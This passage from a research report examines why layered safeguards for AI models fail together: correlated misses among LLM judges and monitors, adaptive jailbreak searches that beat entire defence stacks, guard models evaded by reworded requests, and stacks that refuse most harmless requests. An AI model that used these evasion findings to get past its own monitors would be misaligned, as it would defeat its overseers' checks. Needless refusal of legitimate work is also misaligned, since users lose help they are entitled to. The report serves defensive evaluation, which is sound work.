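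Using judges from different companies helped little. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to only about 1.4 layers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar overlap on a very different task, deciding how two sentences relate logically. Nine judges from seven model families had an average error correlation of 0.39 and, by a different measure of effective number, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that level of correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6.

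Yang's result for the rules is less certain than the result for the judges. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a formal test could not establish independence because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation. On another team's collection of risky code, where every gate missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Even an independent layer can perform poorly. The rules missed 52.9% of the cloud administration actions they should have blocked, a category they were not designed to target.

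More importantly, this was a static test, in which no attacker adapted to the gates. An attacker who had read the 174 rules could write an action that matched none of them, and the pair would then protect no better than the judge alone.

### Why different detectors miss the same attacks

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification would fail independently. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A recent repeat with code written by twelve language models reached the same conclusion. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it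 would have with independent failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this research to systems that detect intruders on computer networks. They wrote that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct", and explained why with a model that allows some attacks to be harder to detect than others. Let P(x) be the probability that the next attack is x, and let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that detectors A and B miss it. Then

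P(both miss) = Σₓ P(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates. The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

Multiplying two detectors' average miss rates can underestimate how often both miss, even if they fail independently on any given attack. Suppose that half of all attacks are easy and neither detector ever misses them, while each detector independently misses 20% of the hard ones. Each has an average miss rate of 10%, so multiplication predicts that both will miss 1% of attacks. In fact, both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard attacks, or 2% of all attacks. This is twice the prediction because the same attacks are hard for both detectors.

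Yang estimated that difficulty of this kind accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The study therefore doesn't establish how much the judges also share flaws.

An attacker who knows both detectors will ignore the frequencies P(x) and choose the attack for which θ_A(x) · θ_B(x) is largest. In the example, an attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both detectors 4% of the time. Two detectors can have zero covariance over ordinary attacks and still both miss one kind of attack, which an attacker can use every time.

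### Seven jailbreak defences, measured three ways

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, ran the comparison with an adaptive attacker. Their main target was Vicuna, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. They protected it with seven defences:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model considers improbable;
- a second text filter, which looks for unusual tokens;
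- two probes, which read the target's internal state at an early and a middle layer of its network;
- a prompt that encourages the target to refuse;
- an aggregator, which runs altered copies of a message and answers according to the majority of the responses;
- a guard model, a separate language model that checks both the message and the answer.

The attacker had 100 harmful goals and used an evolutionary search that recombined framing sentences around each request. It searched separately against each defence, with feedback on which candidates the defence blocked, and repeated the whole process three times. Alotaibi and colleagues later added an attack in which a language model read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, counting one final prompt per goal in each repeat, and the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

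| Defence | Success of the evolutionary attack | Success of the rewriting attack | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

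They then asked whether the defences fail together, and found that this question has three different meanings.

After attacking each defence separately, a tester can check whether the attacks achieved the same goals. Alotaibi and colleagues found correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 for the fifteen pairs of defences without the guard model, but these give no evidence that any particular pair shares a weakness. When they ran the attack repeatedly against the model with no defence, pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The most correlated pair of defences exceeded this control by only 0.026, while the control's three estimates differed by up to 0.094.

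Most of the overlap comes from the goals, because the target produces some harmful answers easily and others hardly ever, whichever defences are in place. When the team adjusted for how often the attack achieved each goal against the undefended model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model in which the defences shared only the difficulty of the goals gave a correlation of 0.487, which is 83% of the observed figure.

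This control changed the paper's conclusions. Its first version reported correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for the pairs it could measure. But the searches shared random numbers, so two defences that had no effect on the attack could appear to fail together because the attacker had run the same search twice. Yang's study cites the first version's range as the closest earlier result, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

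Two defences can be vulnerable on the same goal even if no single prompt gets past both, because one wording may get past defence A and a different wording past defence B. A test of shared inputs therefore sends identical prompts to every defence, which is the case the two-layer formula describes.

The team sent 800 prompts from its searches to all seven defences. Four of them returned the target's own answer to at least 770 of the prompts. Two of those four, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe, blocked no prompts at all, so they had a correlation of exactly 1. That correlation would normally suggest identical blind spots, and only a comparison with the undefended model shows that such a pair is inactive rather than similar.

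**The assembled stack.** The prompts in the shared-input test came from searches against a single defence or no defence. A real attacker would search for a prompt that beats all the defences together, so the last measurement is a joint evaluation. The table compares its result with a composed estimate, which counts a goal as achieved only if the separate attacks achieved it against every defence.

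| Stack | Composed estimate | Best single defence | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven defences | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six defences, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood and unusual-token filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Unusual-token filter and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The composed estimate was too optimistic for every stack except the one with the guard model, where there were too few successful attacks to tell. For six defences together, it predicted an attack success rate of 47%, down from 65% for the best single defence. The actual rate was 57%, so less than half of the expected improvement appeared. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger defence alone. On Llama 2, which is harder to jailbreak, six defences let through 6.3% of attacks, while the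 composed estimate was 1.3%.

Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a much worse estimate, 14%. One reason is that each attack success rate reflects how often the target itself refuses as well as how often the layer misses an attack, so the product counts the target's refusals six times.

Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the defences. Much of it may have a simpler cause. The search is partly random, so it sometimes fails on a goal that it would achieve on another run. Suppose someone runs it twice against the undefended model, with a success rate of 74% each time and the control correlation of 0.62. By the two-layer formula, both runs succeed on only

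0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of the goals. A composed estimate would therefore fall from 74% to 67% with no defence present, and three of the four pairs in the table have composed estimates of 65% to 67%. Requiring success in six separate runs lowers the figure further. This doesn't rescue the composed estimate, but it suggests that testers could improve it by running each attack several times and counting a goal as achieved if any run succeeds.

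Combining results is also difficult because a defence's measured success rate can depend on the attack used to test it. The rewriting attack did much worse than the evolutionary search against the undefended target, as expected, because it tried a median of 24 candidates per goal instead of 720. But against the guard model it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the evolutionary search. The guard model flagged the recombined framing sentences as a jailbreak, but it often allowed requests that the attacking model had reworded to seem harmless. Counting success by either attack gives a rate of 21%. The full stack's 2% probably depends on the attack too, because it was measured with the evolutionary search and the guard model did almost all the blocking.

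A developer who takes each layer's miss rate from a different paper could therefore get an answer that is wrong by any amount. For example, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt containing an optimised string of odd tokens, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the evolutionary search. Multiplying the filter's 0% miss rate from the odd-token test by the other layers' miss rates gives a predicted miss rate of 0% for the whole stack.

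The study used only two small, old models, single messages and one set of goals. Its automated judge recognised only 69% of the responses that a human annotator considered successful attacks, on a sample weighted towards difficult cases. The exact correlations probably won't carry over to current systems, but the need for a control run and the difference between the three measurements don't depend on the age of the model.

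### False refusals accumulate too

Each added layer is another chance to block a harmless request. If layers with false refusal rates r₁, r₂, … block independently, the rate for the whole stack is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) …

Correlation between false refusals helps the defender, because a second filter that blocks the same harmless requests as the first adds no new false refusals. The second filter most useful for catching attacks is one that reacts to different things, but it may also add the most false refusals.

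If the seven jailbreak defences refused harmless requests independently of one another, their combined false refusal rate would be 81%. Their separate refusals overlapped, so combining the individual results gave an estimate of only 60%. But when Alotaibi and colleagues ran the complete stack, it refused 83% of the harmless requests, including 23 that no single defence had refused. The refusal prompt and the aggregator change how the target generates its answer instead of just blocking or passing a message, so in combination with other layers they can cause refusals that no layer would cause alone.

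These rates are far higher than ordinary users would experience, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark that pairs each one with a similar harmful request. The team set the thresholds so that a blocking layer would stop about 1% of general instructions. Still, the estimate erred in the same direction on a separate set of 400 harmless requests. The composed estimate was 90%, and the actual rate was 99.5%.

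Small false positive rates add up in Patil's seven-layer design. Each layer's rate was estimated at between 0% and 3.5%, and the independence formula gave a combined rate of 7.8%, which Patil considered unacceptable for a public service. In a simulation of four of the layers, the combined rate was 13.8%, largely because one filter flagged far more harmless messages than estimated. Requiring a second sign of trouble before blocking reduced the combined rate to 2.9%.

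A fairer comparison holds the false refusal rate constant. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The test involved no attack beyond this rewording. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the best one missed 153 of the requests. The best pair, with either monitor able to block a message, missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless messages. At that rate, the best single monitor would have missed 116, almost as few as the pair.

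When Karne held every combination to 1%, the best pair of this kind missed 163 requests and all seven monitors together missed 184, both more than the 153 missed by the best monitor alone. Most of the loss came from making each monitor flag fewer requests so that the combination stayed within the limit. Correlation explained only a small part of it. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts, but never by more than 23, and the best pair would still have missed 149 if misses had been independent. Averaging two monitors' scores did better for one pair, with 133 misses, so the results depend on how a developer combines layers as well as which layers they use.

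### Choosing layers by their individual scores

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the two best detectors need not make the best pair. A developer who tests a dozen detectors separately and deploys the top two may therefore overlook a better combination. The table below uses invented numbers for three detectors and two equally common types of attack, and assumes that misses are independent within each type.

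| Detector or pair | Misses, type 1 | Misses, type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| C | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| A and B | 0.04% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| A and C | 0.6% | 0.36% | 0.5% |

Detectors A and B have the best individual scores, but together they miss almost four times as many attacks as A and C. Multiplying the detectors' average miss rates wrongly predicts that A and B would miss fewer attacks (1.1%) than A and C (1.6%). In the worst case, where the attacker knows the detectors, attacks succeed six times as often against A and B (3.6%) as against A and C (0.6%).

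Yang found a case in which improving one layer's individual score did not improve the stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but it caught no dangerous action that a stack of the original rules and any three judges would have let through. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own but caught a few that groups of three judges had missed. The result for the pack rests on only 19 newly caught actions, so it does not show that adding rules is generally useless.

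Individual scores can also depend on how testers count referrals. The gates in Yang's study could refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If referrals counted as catches, its miss rate was 1.4%, which made it by far the most accurate judge. If they counted as misses, the rate was 9.8%, which was ordinary. The lower figure makes sense only if somebody reviews the referrals.

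Choosing layers by their results against a single attack is just as risky. Anyone who had seen only the evolutionary search results would have kept the guard model and perhaps dropped everything else. The guard model was probably still the best choice, but the rewriting attack got past it about as often as it got past most of the other defences.

### What separate tests are still good for

Separate tests can identify, with little effort, layers that do nothing against a particular attack. The tester must also attack the undefended system, because block rates alone can be misleading. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but almost none of those would have produced a harmful answer anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts, but these included many more attacks that would have worked.

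Separate tests can also put an upper limit on the joint miss rate without assuming independence. An attack that gets past both layers has to get past the better one, so two layers tested on the same attacks cannot jointly miss more than the lower of their two miss rates. Littlewood and Strigini tighten this limit by testing each type of attack separately:

P(both miss) ≤ Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) · min(Q_A,ᵢ , Q_B,ᵢ),

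where P(Cᵢ) is the share of attacks that belong to type i, and Q_A,ᵢ and Q_B,ᵢ are the two detectors' miss rates for that type. In the invented example, the limit is 10% for A and B and 2% for A and C. The developer would thus know, before any joint test, that A and C together miss at most a fifth as many attacks as A alone. If attackers can choose the type, the largest of the minimums replaces the average, which gives 18% for A and B and 2% for A and C.

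This is the best argument for reporting miss rates by type of attack, a practice Littlewood and Strigini recommended for intrusion detectors more than two decades ago. They also suggested "tailored diversity", in which designers choose each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. But the limit covers only the attack types that the tester has listed, and it holds only if the layers simply block or pass a message. A layer that rewrites the prompt, as the aggregator does, can change what the other layers receive.

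Separate tests also have a statistical advantage, because individual layers fail more often than a good stack and so give developers more failures to learn from. A joint test may produce almost none. All five of Yang's gates missed the same dangerous action only twice in 560, and the seven-defence stack on Llama 2 withstood all 300 attempts. By the calculation used earlier for 6,000 failed attempts, 300 failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%.

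Yang recommends testing the assembled stack, whatever tests of its individual layers show, and so do Alotaibi and colleagues. Yang would first choose layers that work by different mechanisms. Alotaibi and colleagues are more doubtful that measured correlations can guide that choice, because they could not use the correlations they measured to tell pairs of defences apart. They also warn that the result of a joint evaluation applies only to the configuration tested, since putting the same seven defences in a different order creates a different system.

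## How can defences that work alone fail or conflict when combined?

Overlap statistics measure how often layers fail together on a given set of attacks, but they do not show why a combination fails. An attacker may find one input that gets past every detector, one layer may change or remove something that another needs, or training a model for one kind of protection may undo another.

### One input that gets past every detector

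By 2017, most attempts to make image classifiers label attacked images correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject those images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its designers trained it but not its parameters. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack method.

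The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner often did this by treating the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "attacked". They could then fool the classifier and avoid the detector by searching for an image that the combined classifier put in any other wrong class. They measured the distance between the original and altered images as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. One detector, a neural network that takes the classifier's internal state as input, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Evading it raised the average distance from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible to people.

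A detector that used randomness held up better. It ran each image through the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. The first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. An attack optimised against many random versions of the network at once succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it had to change the images about five times as much as usual. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten they had not completely broken.

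Another of the ten was itself a layered defence. It chained simple classifiers that each read a different layer of the network, and it accepted an image only if all of them did. The first classifier caught 62% of the unaware attacker's images of handwritten digits and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary ones. The complete chain wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary images.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences could make a strong one. The first combination compares the classifier's answers for an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling attacked digits from ordinary ones, but an adaptive attack succeeded on every image. For digits, the average distance between the original and attacked images was 4.76, compared with 3.86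 against colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defence.

On CIFAR-10, attacking the combination required a distance of 0.60, less than the 0.95 for colour reduction alone. Adding a check should not make an attack easier, so the search against colour reduction alone was probably the weaker of the two. A second combination used a general classifier and specialists that each handle only some classes. It raised the distance required on digits by 81% but also failed on every image.

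He and colleagues also combined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together. A stack that rejects whatever any of its detectors rejects is equivalent to one detector with the score

D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x)),

so an attacker can search against D as if it were a single defence. Doing so raised the average distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. The table shows how often images built to beat one detector also beat the others.

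| Attack built against | Beats the image detector | Beats the internal-state detector | Beats the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Internal-state detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He and colleagues think this overlap is why the combination added so little protection. It cannot be the whole reason, because images built to evade the density detector, which rejects images whose internal representation is unlike that of the training images, rarely evaded the other two. A tester who only replayed those images would have concluded that the other detectors caught what the density detector missed, although a search against all three found images that evaded them together.

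*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 2025 for language models. Standard attacks on one pipeline succeeded on 0% of a set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack aimed at the whole pipeline succeeded on 71%.

### Why detection is not much easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting suspicious images is not much easier than labelling them correctly if computing time is unlimited. A classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it correctly labels every altered version within that distance. A detector may reject altered versions instead, but it must label the original correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn any detector robust at distance ε into a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

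Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts it, uses the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image x′ that it finds satisfies

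d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust at distance ε, so its label for x′ must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem also covers layered defences, because a classifier combined with any number of layers that only reject images is itself a single detector.

The main limitation is that the search is intractable for a neural network, so nobody can use the resulting classifier in practice. The theorem also does not rule out that efficient detection is much easier than efficient classification. Tramèr still takes the theorem seriously because the construction needs no extra training data, and evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A detector's reported result is therefore suspect if it implies a far better classifier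 than anyone has built.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's designers claimed 75% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. Defences with mathematical guarantees fitted the theorem much better. The best such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at one distance, and the best such classifier had 39% at half that distance.

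The proof requires a measure of distance between inputs and a limit on how far the attacker can change an input. A jailbreak writer can reword a request completely, so the theorem does not apply directly to chatbot filters.

### When one layer changes what another sees

Developers can weaken a stack of defences by combining layers that interfere with one another, even when there is no attack. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an agent protected by four stacked defences against prompt injection completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. In 30 of the 38 failures, the layers' blocks had added up, or an earlier layer had caused a later refusal or rewrite. One layer paraphrased text whose exact wording another layer needed. Another could corrupt file identifiers, and a third could remove the boundaries that a different layer had put around untrusted text. Repairs that preserved this information raised the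 completion rate to 35%, which is still poor. Some simple pairs of defences did better than deeper stacks at lower cost.

A broken connection between layers can also look like good security. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes an experiment with four defences wrapped around an AI agent's memory. The component that ranked retrieved memories lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. The experimenters noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. If the component had failed silently, the result might have looked valid, because an agent that retrieves nothing cannot retrieve a poisoned memory.

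The effect of guardrails may also depend on the model they protect. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents as operators in safety-critical control rooms. Under the same conditions, a full set of guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The suggested explanation is that the guardrails react to structured output, such as a formal request for an action, while Claude Haiku more often put harmful content in ordinary prose. That would explain why the guardrails didn't help Claude Haiku, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them, so chance or some other interaction may have contributed.

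Some developers design layers with these dependencies in mind. The input filter in Sharma and colleagues' system can block attempts to get around the output filter. Cunningham and colleagues went further and used a filter that evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation, because a disguised answer may look harmless on its own.

### When training for one protection undoes another

Protections that change the model itself can conflict even if no layer of defence passes anything to another. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) paired three ways of proving who owns a model or its data with two types of protective training.

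The ownership methods were a watermark, radioactive data and dataset inference. For the watermark, the owner trains the model to give chosen labels to 100 unusual images, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same labels. For radioactive data, the owner makes tiny changes to a tenth of the training images, which leave a measurable trace in any model trained on them. Dataset inference identifies a copy by how it separates the owner's training data. The protective methods were adversarial training and differentially private training, which caps each example's influence on the model and adds noise.

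Three of the six pairs conflicted. The table shows how much the affected protection weakened. The result to the left of each arrow is for that protection alone.

| Pair | Measure | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and private training | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% |
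| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Strength of trace | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |

Private training also weakened the radioactive trace, but the trace remained usable. Dataset inference worked with both private and adversarial training, although it sometimes led to false accusations of theft. Szyller and Asokan chose the thresholds for what counts as a conflict, such as a 10-point loss of accuracy under attack. By that standard, the watermark and adversarial training conflicted on the clothing and CIFAR-10 datasets but not on the digits dataset.

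Two of the conflicts have a clear cause. A watermark requires the model to memorise a few odd examples, which private training is meant to prevent. Adversarial training replaces every training image with an attacked version, which erases the similar small changes in radioactive data. The conflict between the watermark and adversarial training was more surprising because the watermark survived but the model became less robust, so an owner who checked only the watermark would have missed the problem.

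Weakening one protection to save the other did not produce a good compromise. Training the watermark separately, without the privacy limits, restored its accuracy to 97% on digits and 99% on clothing, but it is unclear whether the privacy guarantee still holds. The same approach barely helped with adversarial training.

Adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks and less fair, according to *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such side effects. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture in *SoK* that overfitting and memorisation underlie the side effects of defences in general.

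Developers can predict some conflicts without running an experiment. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, predict a conflict if a later defence overwrites an earlier one's changes or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on (watermarking, for example, relies on memorisation). This rule had a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to combinations that work and ones that don't, so guessing scores 50%.) A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if they act at different stages of development, scored 40% and 36%. Developers can use the first rule to screen out bad combinations with little effort, but the tests covered classifiers and showed only whether a combination worked.

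Language models have similar conflicts. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences one after the other to six small open models. Each pair addressed two different risks out of safety, privacy and fairness. If R₀ is the first risk before any defence, R₁ the risk after the first defence and R₂ the risk after both, the share of the first defence's gain that the second undoes is

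(R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁).

In 57 of 144 cases, the second defence achieved its own aim but undid some of the first one's gain. The loss exceeded a tenth of that gain in 31 cases. Many of the losses were tiny, and Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some may be due to chance. The clearest pattern was that adversarial training for safety undid 19% to 72% of the fairness gain on all six models when applied after either fairness defence.

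The order of training and the choice of model also mattered. In the smallest Llama model, training it to forget private data raised the success rate of harmful requests from 46.7% to 51.0% after one kind of safety training, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after another. For six selected conflicts, Meng and colleagues penalised changes that opposed the first defence's effect inside the model. This prevented all or nearly all of the first defence's loss and kept about 97% or more of the second defence's gain.

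A developer who tests only the risk that a new defence addresses will not notice such losses. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, an overlapping team (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) made 166 comparisons of other risks across 32 defended models. They found a statistically significant change in 77% of the comparisons, usually for the worse. Direct questions sometimes missed an increase in risk that stronger probes, such as attempts to extract private data, revealed.

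### How layers raise an attacker's costs

Layering defences can still help. Even the defeated combinations of image defences usually forced the attacker to change the image more. This had little practical value because the changes stayed invisible, but attacking a chatbot takes queries and time and gets accounts closed, and increases in these burdens matter more.

Suppose each message an attacker tries has a 1% chance of passing one filter and, independently, a 1% chance of passing another. An attacker who learns nothing from failures needs 100 attempts on average to pass one filter and 10,000 to pass both. If the service closes accounts after a few suspicious messages, the second filter could make the attack impractical. The second filter offers much less protection against someone who can search for a working attack on a private copy of both filters, or who gets one from someone else.

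Combining defences may also limit the damage. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) scored information leaks on a scale where 1 means full disclosure. Defences that relied on the model's own behaviour each allowed a leak scoring 0.9 or more when used alone. Together they still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10. Output filtering alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, so in this test the choice of defence mattered more than the number.

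### A protocol for joint evaluation

The following procedure tests the system that users and attackers will actually meet.

1. Fix the deployed configuration. Record the model, the layers and their order, every threshold, the tools available and what a refusal reveals to the user. State the threat model, including the number of attempts. Then run some harmless tasks and log what each layer receives, to catch missing or altered information before any attack begins.

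2. Test the components for diagnosis. Attack the unprotected model and each layer separately, using strong attacks, to find layers that do nothing. A layer that fails against an attacker who does not even know about it needs no further testing.

3. Attack the whole. The attacker should search for inputs that pass every layer and still achieve the harmful goal, using several methods and repeated runs. The search also has to be long enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the leak rate for prompt sandwiching rose from 0.4% over 25 rounds to 3.8% over 277. If no attack succeeds, report the budget along with the result.

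4. Remove one layer at a time and attack again. The contribution of layer i is

   success rate without layer i − success rate of the full stack.

Each time a layer is removed, the test needs a new attack search, because replaying old attacks would miss ones that work only on the reduced stack. Removing one layer at a time from a seven-layer stack takes eight joint tests, including one of the full stack, instead of the 128 needed to test every subset. A layer with a measured contribution near zero may still be useful. If two layers stop the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both could be disastrous. Testing the removal of both before dropping either would reveal this overlap.

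5. Measure false refusals on the whole, along with the share of ordinary tasks completed. Compare stacks at the same overall false refusal rate. McKenzie and colleagues did this by adjusting the thresholds of every pipeline until it refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the share of attacks caught when a detector flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If a defence involved further training, test the other risks again too.

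6. Repeat after each change to the model, the layers, their order or their thresholds. Replaying attacks that succeeded before is a cheap first check, but the changed system also needs a new search.

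## What have contests between attack teams and defence teams measured?

Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often do a poor job of attacking their own defences. A contest assigns attack and defence to rival teams and rewards each for winning. Organisers have run such contests for image classifiers, chatbots and coding assistants, but the rules differ so much that a good score can mean very different things.

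### High averages and poor worst cases

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes an early contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Attack teams submitted programs that altered photographs, and defence teams submitted classifiers. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished images, then ran every defence on the altered images. For each batch, they set a random limit on how far any pixel could change, from 4 to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Attackers could neither see nor query the defences they would face, so in effect both sides moved at the same time.

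A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks and images. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
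| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning classifier mislabelled nearly nine in ten images under one attack, while the defence with the best worst-case score finished 24th. The average gave every attack equal weight, and the published scores imply that 145 attacks counted, so that one attack lowered the winner's average by only about 0.6 percentage points. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the baseline classifier, reports that it labelled 97.9% of unaltered images correctly. The baseline's accuracy could therefore be 98%, 77% or 2%, depending on who chose the inputs.

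Even the last column of the table is generous to the defences, because a real attacker could use a different program for each image.

The results also roughly bound the game's equilibrium value if players could choose only among the submitted programs. The 24th-ranked classifier got at most 46.4% of images wrong against any submitted attack, and the second-ranked attack caused errors on at least 34.1% of images against any submitted defence. If both sides played optimal mixed strategies, the error rate would therefore lie between about 34% and 46%. The winning defence's average error rate was only 4.7%, because most attacks were much weaker than the best ones and no attacker could respond to that defence.

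A contest at the next year's conference gave weak attacks less influence. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*, the organisers tested each classifier against only the five best attacks, and chose a new five every two weeks. Attackers could also send each model up to 1,000 queries per image.

### A contest that one mistake would decide

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest much closer to the definition of worst-case robustness. Defenders would build a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would get its code and parameters and could submit any image, with no limit on pixel changes. An image would count only if at least three people checked it and all agreed that it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. One confident wrong answer on such an image would break the defence,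 and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

These rules largely address Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that real attackers don't restrict themselves to tiny changes. They also account for usefulness. A classifier could abstain on every attack, but it could abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary images and had to classify the rest correctly. That limit is generous, since few products could refuse a fifth of normal requests.

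Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues warned that uninteresting defences would pass it, and they built one to show this. It added a little random noise to each image and rounded the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. This completely stopped the two attacks that changed individual pixels, for much the same reason that obfuscated gradients stop a gradient search.

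In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% against all the fixed attacks while abstaining on a fifth of the images. According to an April 2020 note on the project's web page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full two-sided contest. The project's code was last changed in September 2020, according to a check four years later by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The full contest seems never to have taken place, so the only results come from the test with fixed attacks, which its own designers had called inadequate.

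### Keeping a six-character secret

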